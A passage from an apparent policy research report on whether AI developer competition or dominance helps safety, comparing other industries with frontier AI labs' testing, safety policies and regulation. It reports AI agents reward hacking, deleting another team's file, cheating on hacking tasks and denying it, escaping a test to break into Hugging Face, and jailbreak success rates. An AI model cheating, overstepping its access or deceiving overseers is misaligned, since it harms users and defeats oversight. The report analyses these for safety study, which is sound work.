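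A foreign rival can reverse the case for merging. If three American companies merge and one Chinese company remains, four competitors become two. In Polborn's example with a decisive advantage, the chance of catastrophe then rises from 35% to 42%. In Armstrong's model, with μ at 0.9 and enmity at 1, the chance falls from 82% to 70% because the average lead is larger. The merged company might also be further ahead than any of the three had been, which would strengthen Armstrong's case. Gan leaves out foreign rivals.

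Finally, none of these models includes the harm a monopolist could do with its power. If a single company built AGI without an accident and then used it to control a government, the outcome would be classed as a success. Suppose that replacing three rivals with one company would cut the chance of an accidental catastrophe from 20% to 5%. If a seizure of power would be equally bad, the change would be worth making only if it raised the chance of a seizure by less than about 16 percentage points.

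*The Polarity Problem* argues that a world with several power-seeking AGIs tends to be safer than a world with one. The claim is about AI systems, not companies, and one company could build several.

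## Market power and safety in other industries

Formal models can support either more competition or less, depending on their assumptions. Records of accidents, false test results and loan defaults in other industries show what happened when competition or profits changed. These results are also mixed, largely because the industries differ in who is harmed by a firm's carelessness and who notices it.

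### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and much of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied how this affects their work, using data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein predicted each project's importance from facts scientists knew at the start, such as how many papers already discussed the protein. Projects at the 90th percentile of importance were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to involve a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

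Important proteins might be harder to study, but quality fell less steeply with importance among federally funded groups whose job is to map a wide variety of proteins and who care less about publishing first. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields. Those who believed a project was very competitive chose to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

The closest parallel in AI is the timing of a new model's release. The most valuable models attract the most competition, so developers may hurry most to release the models that most need testing. In biology, later teams repeated many of the poor experiments, at about $120,000 each, and eventually recovered most of the lost quality. A developer can often repair a faulty chatbot after release too, but it cannot recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded.

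### Inspectors who need customers

Competition can also corrupt a safety check if the customer wants a pass more than an accurate result. Most American states that test vehicle emissions leave the job to private garages, which also hope to sell repairs to the drivers they test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate, which averaged 93%, by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. The effect is small, but only 7% of cars fail, so for each additional competitor a garage passed about one more in every hundred cars that should have failed.

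Several comparisons suggest that garages were competing for drivers. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when competitors were nearby. Newly opened garages, which had few regular customers, responded about four times as strongly to competition as established ones. For cars made from 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to manipulate, Bennett and colleagues found almost no effect of competition. A test that is hard to cheat can therefore protect safety even where competition is strong.

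The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) used 15 million inspections of older cars to study what happened when a competitor arrived. The existing company's pass rate for the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Its pass rate on the emissions test rose from 90% to about 95%, so inspectors rejected about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution in those areas increased by about 20%.

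Most of the change came when a monopoly gained its first competitor, and additional competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already had competitors. If AI worked the same way, going from three leading developers to two would do little for safety, while going from two to one could do a lot. But a Chilean inspection monopoly holds a government contract that fixes its prices and that it can lose for cheating, and a dominant AI developer would have no such contract.

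Barahona and colleagues found no increase in traffic accidents, although inspectors had also become more lenient about brakes and other safety equipment. This may be because drivers who notice bad brakes will repair them or drive more carefully, even if the car passed inspection. Drivers have much less reason to repair an exhaust that mainly harms other people. Car manufacturers can cheat for similar reasons. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fiercer competition to more emissions cheating by manufacturers.

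Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings that investors rely on. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings grew from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that the two older agencies gave higher and less informative ratings where Fitch had grown more. Companies with "junk" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with good ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

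Becker and Milbourn suggest that agencies protect their reputations because accuracy brings in future profits, and that competition reduced those profits. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) disputes their result, finding no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) found that the older agencies' ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, another competitor, gained share. The effect of competition may therefore depend on who the new competitor is.

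The closest parallel in AI is the safety auditor, which Illinois will require frontier developers to have. If developers can choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one, especially if nobody can tell for years which was right. Barahona and colleagues suggest assigning each driver to a particular inspection station, and a regulator could assign auditors to developers in the same way. Several auditing firms could then operate without competing to be lenient.

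Competition between people who judge companies can also improve their accuracy. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Hong and Kacperczyk that found benefits from competition among stock analysts. Investors who use analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly and soon find out whether a forecast was right, but a bond rating may take ten or twenty years to prove wrong.

### Banks with a future to lose

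The best-known argument that secure profits make firms careful comes from banking. In the United States, the government insured bank deposits for a premium that did not depend on how much risk the bank took. A bank could keep the profit from a successful gamble and leave the insurer with much of the loss from a failed one. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) asked why this arrangement worked well for most of its first fifty years and then had serious problems in the 1980s.

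Keeley's answer was *charter value*, the value of the future profits that a bank's licence allows it to earn and that it loses if it fails. Suppose a bank can lend safely and earn 10, or gamble and earn 30 with a probability of 80%. If the gamble fails, the bank closes and its owners get nothing. With a charter value of V,

safe lending is worth 10 + V

the gamble is worth 0.8 × (30 + V) = 24 + 0.8V.

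The bank lends safely only if its charter value, V, is above 70. At a charter value of 100, safe lending is worth 110 and the gamble 104. If new competitors reduce the charter value to 50, safe lending is worth 60 and the gamble 64, so the bank gambles.

Keeley tested this with data on 85 large banks between 1970 and 1986, and found that banks took more risk as competition reduced their charter values. However, large swings in interest rates also hurt many lenders in those years, and later studies of charter value and risk have had mixed results. Similarly, an AI developer that expects enormous profits for as long as the public and the government trust it has more to lose from an accident than a start-up that is about to run out of money.

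John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued the opposite in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). They pointed out that borrowers also choose how much risk to take. A bank with market power charges more for loans, and a business with expensive debts needs a riskier project to make borrowing worthwhile. More of these businesses then fail, so the bank's loans become less safe. Competition lowers interest rates, which makes borrowers more cautious.

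A similar effect is possible in AI. Suppose a dominant developer charges a hospital so much for a model that the hospital can no longer afford a doctor to check the model's advice. The high price has made the hospital less safe, even if the model is excellent. Keeley's argument is about the risks the developer takes, while Boyd and De Nicoló's is about the risks its customers take, so a dominant developer could be careful itself and still lead its customers to be less careful.

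### Airlines

Aviation has some of the best accident records of any industry. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits, so that the cost of an accident could not distort the result. An airline with an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At early-1980s rates, this was a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

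The effect was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it does not simply reflect managers who are good at both profits and safety. It was most noticeable among small airlines, with no clear effect among large ones. Closer supervision by the aviation regulator may have left large airlines less freedom to cut safety spending, or they may have found it easier to borrow in a bad year.

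Rose's results are therefore better evidence that financial trouble is dangerous than that dominance is beneficial. A small AI company that can't raise more money may cut its testing, but it doesn't follow that Google would test more if its profits doubled. Rose's data also showed no rise in accident risk after the United States opened the airline business to much more competition in 1978.

A later study complicates the link between profits and safety. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, according to the university's summary. Airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Madsen doubted that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target. By this account,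 the AI company most at risk would be one just short of its quarterly target, like the company in Sharma's case, which has already promised delivery when its safety team asks for more tests.

### Nuclear plants and hospitals

Nuclear power is the strongest example of competition without a loss of safety. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, electric utilities sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies. The government had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the independent companies had to sell electricity at market prices. Many people feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

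*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that were sold to new owners with those that stayed under price regulation. The sold reactors had, if anything, fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and exposed their workers to less radiation, while producing more electricity. Hausman attributes this to the cost of a shutdown. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so in a competitive market its owner loses a large profit every day it stands idle. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers lost less from a shutdown.

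The improvement may not have been real. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected several problems in the emergency shutdown data and found a much smaller effect, which lost statistical significance when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. The most cautious conclusion is that competition did not noticeably harm routine safety.

Hausman stresses that this depended on a strict regulator with the power to shut down an unsafe plant. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events. Hausman also warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, since few future profits are left to protect.

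Something similar happened briefly in AI when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If developers expected to lose sales whenever officials found a serious fault, even those with close rivals would have a reason to find it first. This would work best with published standards and regular inspections, as nuclear plants have.

Hospitals provide the best evidence that competition can save lives. *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (Kessler and McClellan, 2000) studied elderly American heart attack patients whose treatment the government paid for at fixed prices. In 1991, patients in the least competitive areas were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive areas. In England, a 2006 reform let patients choose their hospital while the government fixed the prices. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra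 and Propper, 2013) found that after the reform, death rates fell more where patients had more hospitals to choose from.

England had tried a different kind of competition in the 1990s, when hospitals could also compete on price and buyers knew little about death rates. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that waiting times fell in competitive areas but more heart-attack patients died. Hospitals had apparently shortened waits, which buyers could see, at the expense of less visible aspects of care. AI developers also compete on price, and work on abilities that customers can easily compare, such as speed and coding skill, may similarly crowd out work on hidden faults.

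### When rivalry makes firms careful

Three factors explain much of the difference between these cases: who suffers from a mistake, who can detect it, and what it costs the firm.

| Setting | Who bears most of the harm | Can buyers judge safety or accuracy? | What a failure costs the firm | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | People who breathe the air | Yes, but many want a false pass | Little, unless officials catch it | Worse |
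| Credit ratings | Investors | Only after years | Reputation, slowly | Disputed, possibly worse |
| Insured banks | The deposit insurer | Poorly, and depositors have little reason to try | All future profits | Worse in Keeley's study |
| Nuclear plants | Workers and neighbours | No, but a regulator can | Profits during a shutdown | No worse |
| Hospitals with fixed prices | Patients | Partly | Patients and income | Better |

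Competition improves safety when it punishes carelessness, as when careless hospitals lose patients or badly run reactors stand idle. It harms safety when customers reward carelessness, as drivers do when they choose a lenient inspection garage. A regulator can change whether carelessness is punished or rewarded, even when buyers know nothing about safety. For example, electricity customers may not know how well the local reactor is maintained, but its owner loses money if an inspector orders it to close.

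Profits help safety when a firm would lose them by being careless. The banks Keeley studied had this incentive, and so did the reactor owners, even though they sold electricity in a competitive market. A firm can therefore have profits to protect without dominating its market. A dominant firm whose customers cannot leave may keep its profits even after a serious mistake, which gives it little reason to be careful.

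### Frontier AI by the same tests

A frontier developer is most like a hospital when its models make ordinary errors. If a coding model deletes a customer's files, the customer suffers the damage, notices it and can switch to another developer. Competition should make such errors rarer, as it does in Tsoy's model. Customers may not notice subtler errors, such as a security flaw that a model introduces into their software and nobody exploits for two years.

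For misuse, the developer's incentives are more like those of a New York garage. A safeguard that refuses dangerous requests also refuses some harmless ones, so many customers would prefer a weaker one. If a model keeps refusing a legitimate security researcher's requests, the researcher may switch to a more permissive competitor, and so may a criminal. The people whom misuse might harm are usually not customers and have no say in the choice. New developers with few customers have the most to gain from being permissive, as newly opened garages did.

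The risk of losing control of an AI system is harder to compare with risks in other industries. Loss of control could harm everyone, including the developer's own staff and investors, but customers cannot judge the risk by using a model. The people best able to judge it work for the developer. State laws on frontier AI mainly require plans and reports, not inspections like those at a nuclear plant.

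Keeley's argument assumes that a cautious bank keeps its future profits, whereas a cautious AI developer may lose them to a rival that moves faster. The argument may therefore not hold for AI, even though a catastrophe would probably end the developer's profits. Suppose that, in the bank example, choosing safety brought a 30% chance of losing the charter value. Safe lending would then be worth 10 + 0.7V, which is less than the gamble's 24 + 0.8V however large V is, and larger future profits would make the gamble more attractive.

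If caution brought only a 5% chance of losing V, the bank would lend safely whenever V was above about 93. A dominant developer is closer to this second bank, because no rival is near enough to take its position during a delay. Banking therefore gives some hope that dominance makes a developer careful, if its lead is secure and it expects that an accident would end that lead.

### Frequent accidents and rare catastrophes

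None of these studies measures the effect of competition on catastrophes, though the airline data come closest. Rose's sample of about 120 fatal accidents gave only an imprecise estimate of how profits affected such accidents, and researchers have fewer AI catastrophes to study.

The nuclear evidence has the same problem. If each reactor had a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, fifty reactors would have about a 95% chance of running for ten years without one. If competition doubled the yearly risk, that chance would still be about 90%. A regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from a decade without a disaster about whether competition had doubled the risk.

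Researchers therefore count smaller failures and assume that these rise and fall with the risk of large ones, as Hausman openly does. This assumption is often reasonable. Blandford and May argue that the nuclear industry should study minor incidents because they may foreshadow larger accidents. A worn valve that causes a brief shutdown might cause a much worse failure when combined with other faults.

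But a firm can reduce common accidents while a rare danger grows. On the day the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, visiting managers were marking the rig's seven years without an injury that made a worker miss work. Preventing falls and crushed fingers had done little to prevent a blowout in the well. An AI developer could similarly make its chatbot give fewer wrong answers every month without learning whether the model would resist being shut down.

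Safety records also become outdated faster in AI. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so last year's incidents are a fair guide to next year's. A new AI model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, such as escaping from a test environment or deceiving the people who monitor it, so even a long safe record with the old model is little evidence about the new one.

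The most useful small failures to track would be those that happen in the same way a catastrophe could. For loss of control, a developer could record how often its models get around restrictions in internal use, how far they get and whether anyone notices in time. These events are common enough to count. Comparing them across companies would be a better way to test whether competition makes developers careless than comparing customers' complaints.

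## How rivalry has affected testing and release at AI companies

Outsiders have only recently been able to compare how often different companies' models misbehave. Most of what they know about the effects of rivalry comes from employees' accounts of rushed testing, from missing documents and from changes to the companies' safety policies.

### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to draw attention away from Google and gave safety staff nine days to test the model. The staff worked 20-hour days. Their results suggested that the model was safe enough to release, but they had no time to double-check them. The Journal's sources said a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed. In its safety report, published almost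 three months after the launch, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness a medium risk, low enough for release.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, and that people involved blamed competition. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Automation may do that for tests made up of thousands of standard questions, but it helps less when a tester has to think of a danger nobody has considered.

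In 2023, Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would publish a safety report with each significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published the first report on it about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 that July and published a report in August. A late report does not prove that a company skipped the tests. Lack of money does not explain Google's delay, since it could easily have afforded to publish on time.

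Even thorough testing before a model's release may come too late if employees are already using the model. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work on one model only after employees had been using it widely for some time. None of the other companies explained how its outside tests related to internal use.

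### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025 to let it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened earlier promises to pause. They warned that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

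Such a condition makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with hacking from one company's model, a second company protects fewer people by refusing. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a model that resists correction adds a new danger even if another company has already released one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example of how a company's caution can depend on its lead over competitors. The first version, in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic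 ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the most careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It also acknowledges that this had not yet happened. Anthropic therefore gave up its commitment to pause because it expected this problem, before any rival had forced it to choose.

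Anthropic still promises in the policy to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker.

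A single careless competitor close behind would release Anthropic from both promises, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The policy thus resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take more precautions as its lead grows. The policy is good evidence that Anthropic's managers believe a large lead would let them be more careful, but weaker evidence that they would be, because the company itself judges whether it has a significant lead and the promise ends when it thinks the lead has gone.

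These clauses may soon matter. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the research threshold, judging by the models it expected to build. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. OpenAI's best public models are about as capable as Anthropic's, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor was close.

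People who follow Anthropic disagree about whether it broke its word. The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause. A critic replied in a discussion of the same title on the forum LessWrong that the old policy read as unconditional and that Anthropic could have written the condition into it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider all such promises worthless.

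The new policy did add some obligations. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that only employees use. If it goes ahead largely because rivals would create the same danger anyway, both its board and an independent trust that helps choose the board must approve the report. Anthropic also sets itself public goals. It planned to build an automated system by January 2027 that would be as good as all the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished the system in October.

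On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is the best evidence that a company with close rivals can choose to wait. Anthropic had raised enough money to afford the pause, and its own staff can still use the models. Nobody yet knows whether Anthropic would continue the pause if OpenAI launched a much better model.

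### Research that Google DeepMind kept to itself

Rivalry can also lead a company to withhold research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Researchers had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing, and the company could delay generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months. One researcher said they could not imagine Google publishing the 2017 research behind today's language models now.

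Secrecy about how to build a more powerful model might slow competitors down, which could be good for safety. But two of the papers that DeepMind reportedly blocked would have helped outsiders judge risks. One described weaknesses in ChatGPT, and DeepMind worried that publishing it would look hostile. The other compared Google's Gemini unfavourably with GPT-4. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked papers about security flaws, and said it told other companies about such flaws before publishing them.

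A dominant developer would have less reason to fear that competitors would copy its research. It would also have less to gain from publishing, since it would not need to impress researchers who might otherwise join a rival. Even so, Bell Labs published a great deal under AT&T's monopoly.

### When rivalry raises standards

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies also compete to look responsible. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. By this account, a leading company can improve its rivals' practices. Amodei concedes that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic's success is good for safety.

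The spread of safety policies fits this account. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Meta and xAI produced their own in 2025. But governments were also pressing for such policies, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to write them. The spread of conditions that depend on what rivals do suggests that companies can also copy each other's weaknesses.

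Criticism from competitors may also have some effect. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic objected publicly when xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. xAI published one the following month, though it may have intended to do so anyway.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some of the usual safeguards switched off. In one of OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's answered more and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. Each company thus learned about its models' faults from a rival that had no reason to excuse them. Such cooperation is fragile. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

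There is less evidence that companies win business by being careful. Anthropic has the highest score in the AI Safety Index and the largest share of American businesses' spending on access to models, but many of those businesses may choose it because its models write code well. Some customers want fewer restrictions. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model.

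### Wealth and safety results

Google and Meta make large profits but do no better on safety than OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that large profits do not make developers careful. For the AI Safety Index, seven independent experts graded the companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators, such as outside testing and protection for whistleblowers, using evidence gathered up to early June. Meta scored 1.32 on a scale where 4.0 corresponds to an A. The scores of four other developers appear below.

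The table also gives results from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. These results measure *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and repeated each version five times. In one scenario, a model that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

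| Developer | AI Safety Index score | Share of runs in which a model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

Google's results are the most informative because the same wealthy company made all three models. Its advertising profits cannot explain why one cheated almost eight times as often as another. Differences in the models' age, size and training are more likely causes. Neon also did worse than Astra at resisting attempts to get help with weapons. A single attempt succeeded against Neon 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for Astra.

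In China, the cloud division of the giant retailer Alibaba scored 0.87 on the index, and the much smaller Z.ai scored 0.88, so wealth evidently does not guarantee a good score. The scores match success in AI more closely, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in both sales and safety. But that link could exist because safety attracts customers, because sales pay for safety staff, or because skilled researchers produce both.

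Both measures have limits. The index relies mainly on what companies publish, so it rewards openness and cannot fully distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. The reviewers thought even the top-ranked companies' plans for controlling very powerful AI were inadequate. Gray Swan's test covers ordinary tasks, and a model that behaves well on them may still cheat on others. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks in July, and that all five cheated and most denied it when asked.

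OpenAI's low figures may also reflect an embarrassing incident in July 2026, when some of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the site Hugging Face to look for the answers. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to reduce cheating, regardless of its profits or what its rivals were doing.

With so few companies, almost any explanation can seem to fit. If someone ranks four companies by safety and then by an unrelated characteristic, such as the age of their chief executives, there is a one in twelve chance that the rankings will match exactly or be exact opposites. With ten such characteristics, there is about a 58% chance that at least one will fit in either of these ways.

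Following one company over time would be more convincing. Researchers could compare how long it tested models when a rival was about to launch and when no launch was expected, much as Hill and Stein compared biologists working on popular and neglected proteins. Companies would first have to disclose when they finished training each model, who tested it and for how long.

### Rules that make every developer wait

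A rule that made every developer wait could give them the extra time that a dominant company might have, without any company needing to become dominant. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research.

The Future of Life Institute points out that in June, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-funded developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that each could verify. Neither company offered to stop first or specified what would start or end the pause.

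Amodei's November proposals are more specific. They would require developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and give independent evaluators inside the company the same kind of access as employees. They would also let governments block dangerous training. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model internally to help build the next one, which could be as long as the 90-day delay in Sharma's example.

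Amodei still opposes stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has already voluntarily admitted independent evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not binding, encourages other companies to take similar steps. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering whether to make the accord binding.

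David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors. The worry is reasonable because a rule that cost $50 million a year to follow would take less than a tenth of 1% of Anthropic's revenue, but might take everything a start-up earned. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to pass safety laws without shielding the leading companies from competition.

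But different parts of the plan would affect competitors differently. Expensive audits would favour large companies unless small ones were exempt, as they are from some of California's requirements. A waiting period for much stronger models would mainly restrict the companies at the frontier and give others time to catch up. Sacks's charge is stronger against the paperwork than against the waiting period. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by applying the rules only above a certain level of computing power or revenue, and by having officials independent of the companies enforce them.

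Insurance could also impose common standards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests covering the largest developers against catastrophes through a mutual insurer, which they would own together. Each developer would then have a stake in the others' precautions, because one company's disaster would raise everyone's costs and damage the industry's reputation. The insurer would have a monopoly, so developers couldn't shop around for a more lenient one, but several companies would still build AI. The government would probably have to make such insurance compulsory.

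### Competition law and joint pauses

AI companies that privately agreed to slow down could break the law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay products resembles an agreement to limit supply. Safety concerns may not excuse such an agreement. In 1978, an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defense and said that anyone who thought competition itself was harmful should take the argument to Congress.

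Regulators have good reason to distrust joint delays. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. A joint delay by AI companies could similarly save them billions in computing costs and relieve the pressure to cut prices, while doing little for safety.

An AI company can lawfully slow down by deciding on its own to wait, as Anthropic did in November. Companies can also jointly ask the government for a rule and then obey it. Congress could exempt safety agreements from the Sherman Act, and the Defense Production Act already protects some voluntary agreements that the government approves. Merging the companies would not avoid antitrust law, because competition authorities could try to block a merger that created a dominant developer.

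### Foreign rivals and downloadable models

A rule that applies only in the United States still leaves American companies competing with foreign ones. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and progress at the same speed as the Americans. If American companies had to wait 90 days before using any much stronger new model in their research, two waits would use up nearly the whole lead. The Chinese companies might catch up more slowly if they rely on imitating American models, since slower American progress would give them less to imitate. A dominant American developer that paused on its own would face the same problem.

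Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help them respond to an accident, but it would not let either country check whether the other was secretly training a stronger model.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control. Some open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had among the highest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test. China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, which both release open-weight models, had the two lowest scores in the AI Safety Index. A government could ban companies from offering such a model as a service, and a dominant developer could withhold its own models, but neither could delete copies that people have already downloaded.
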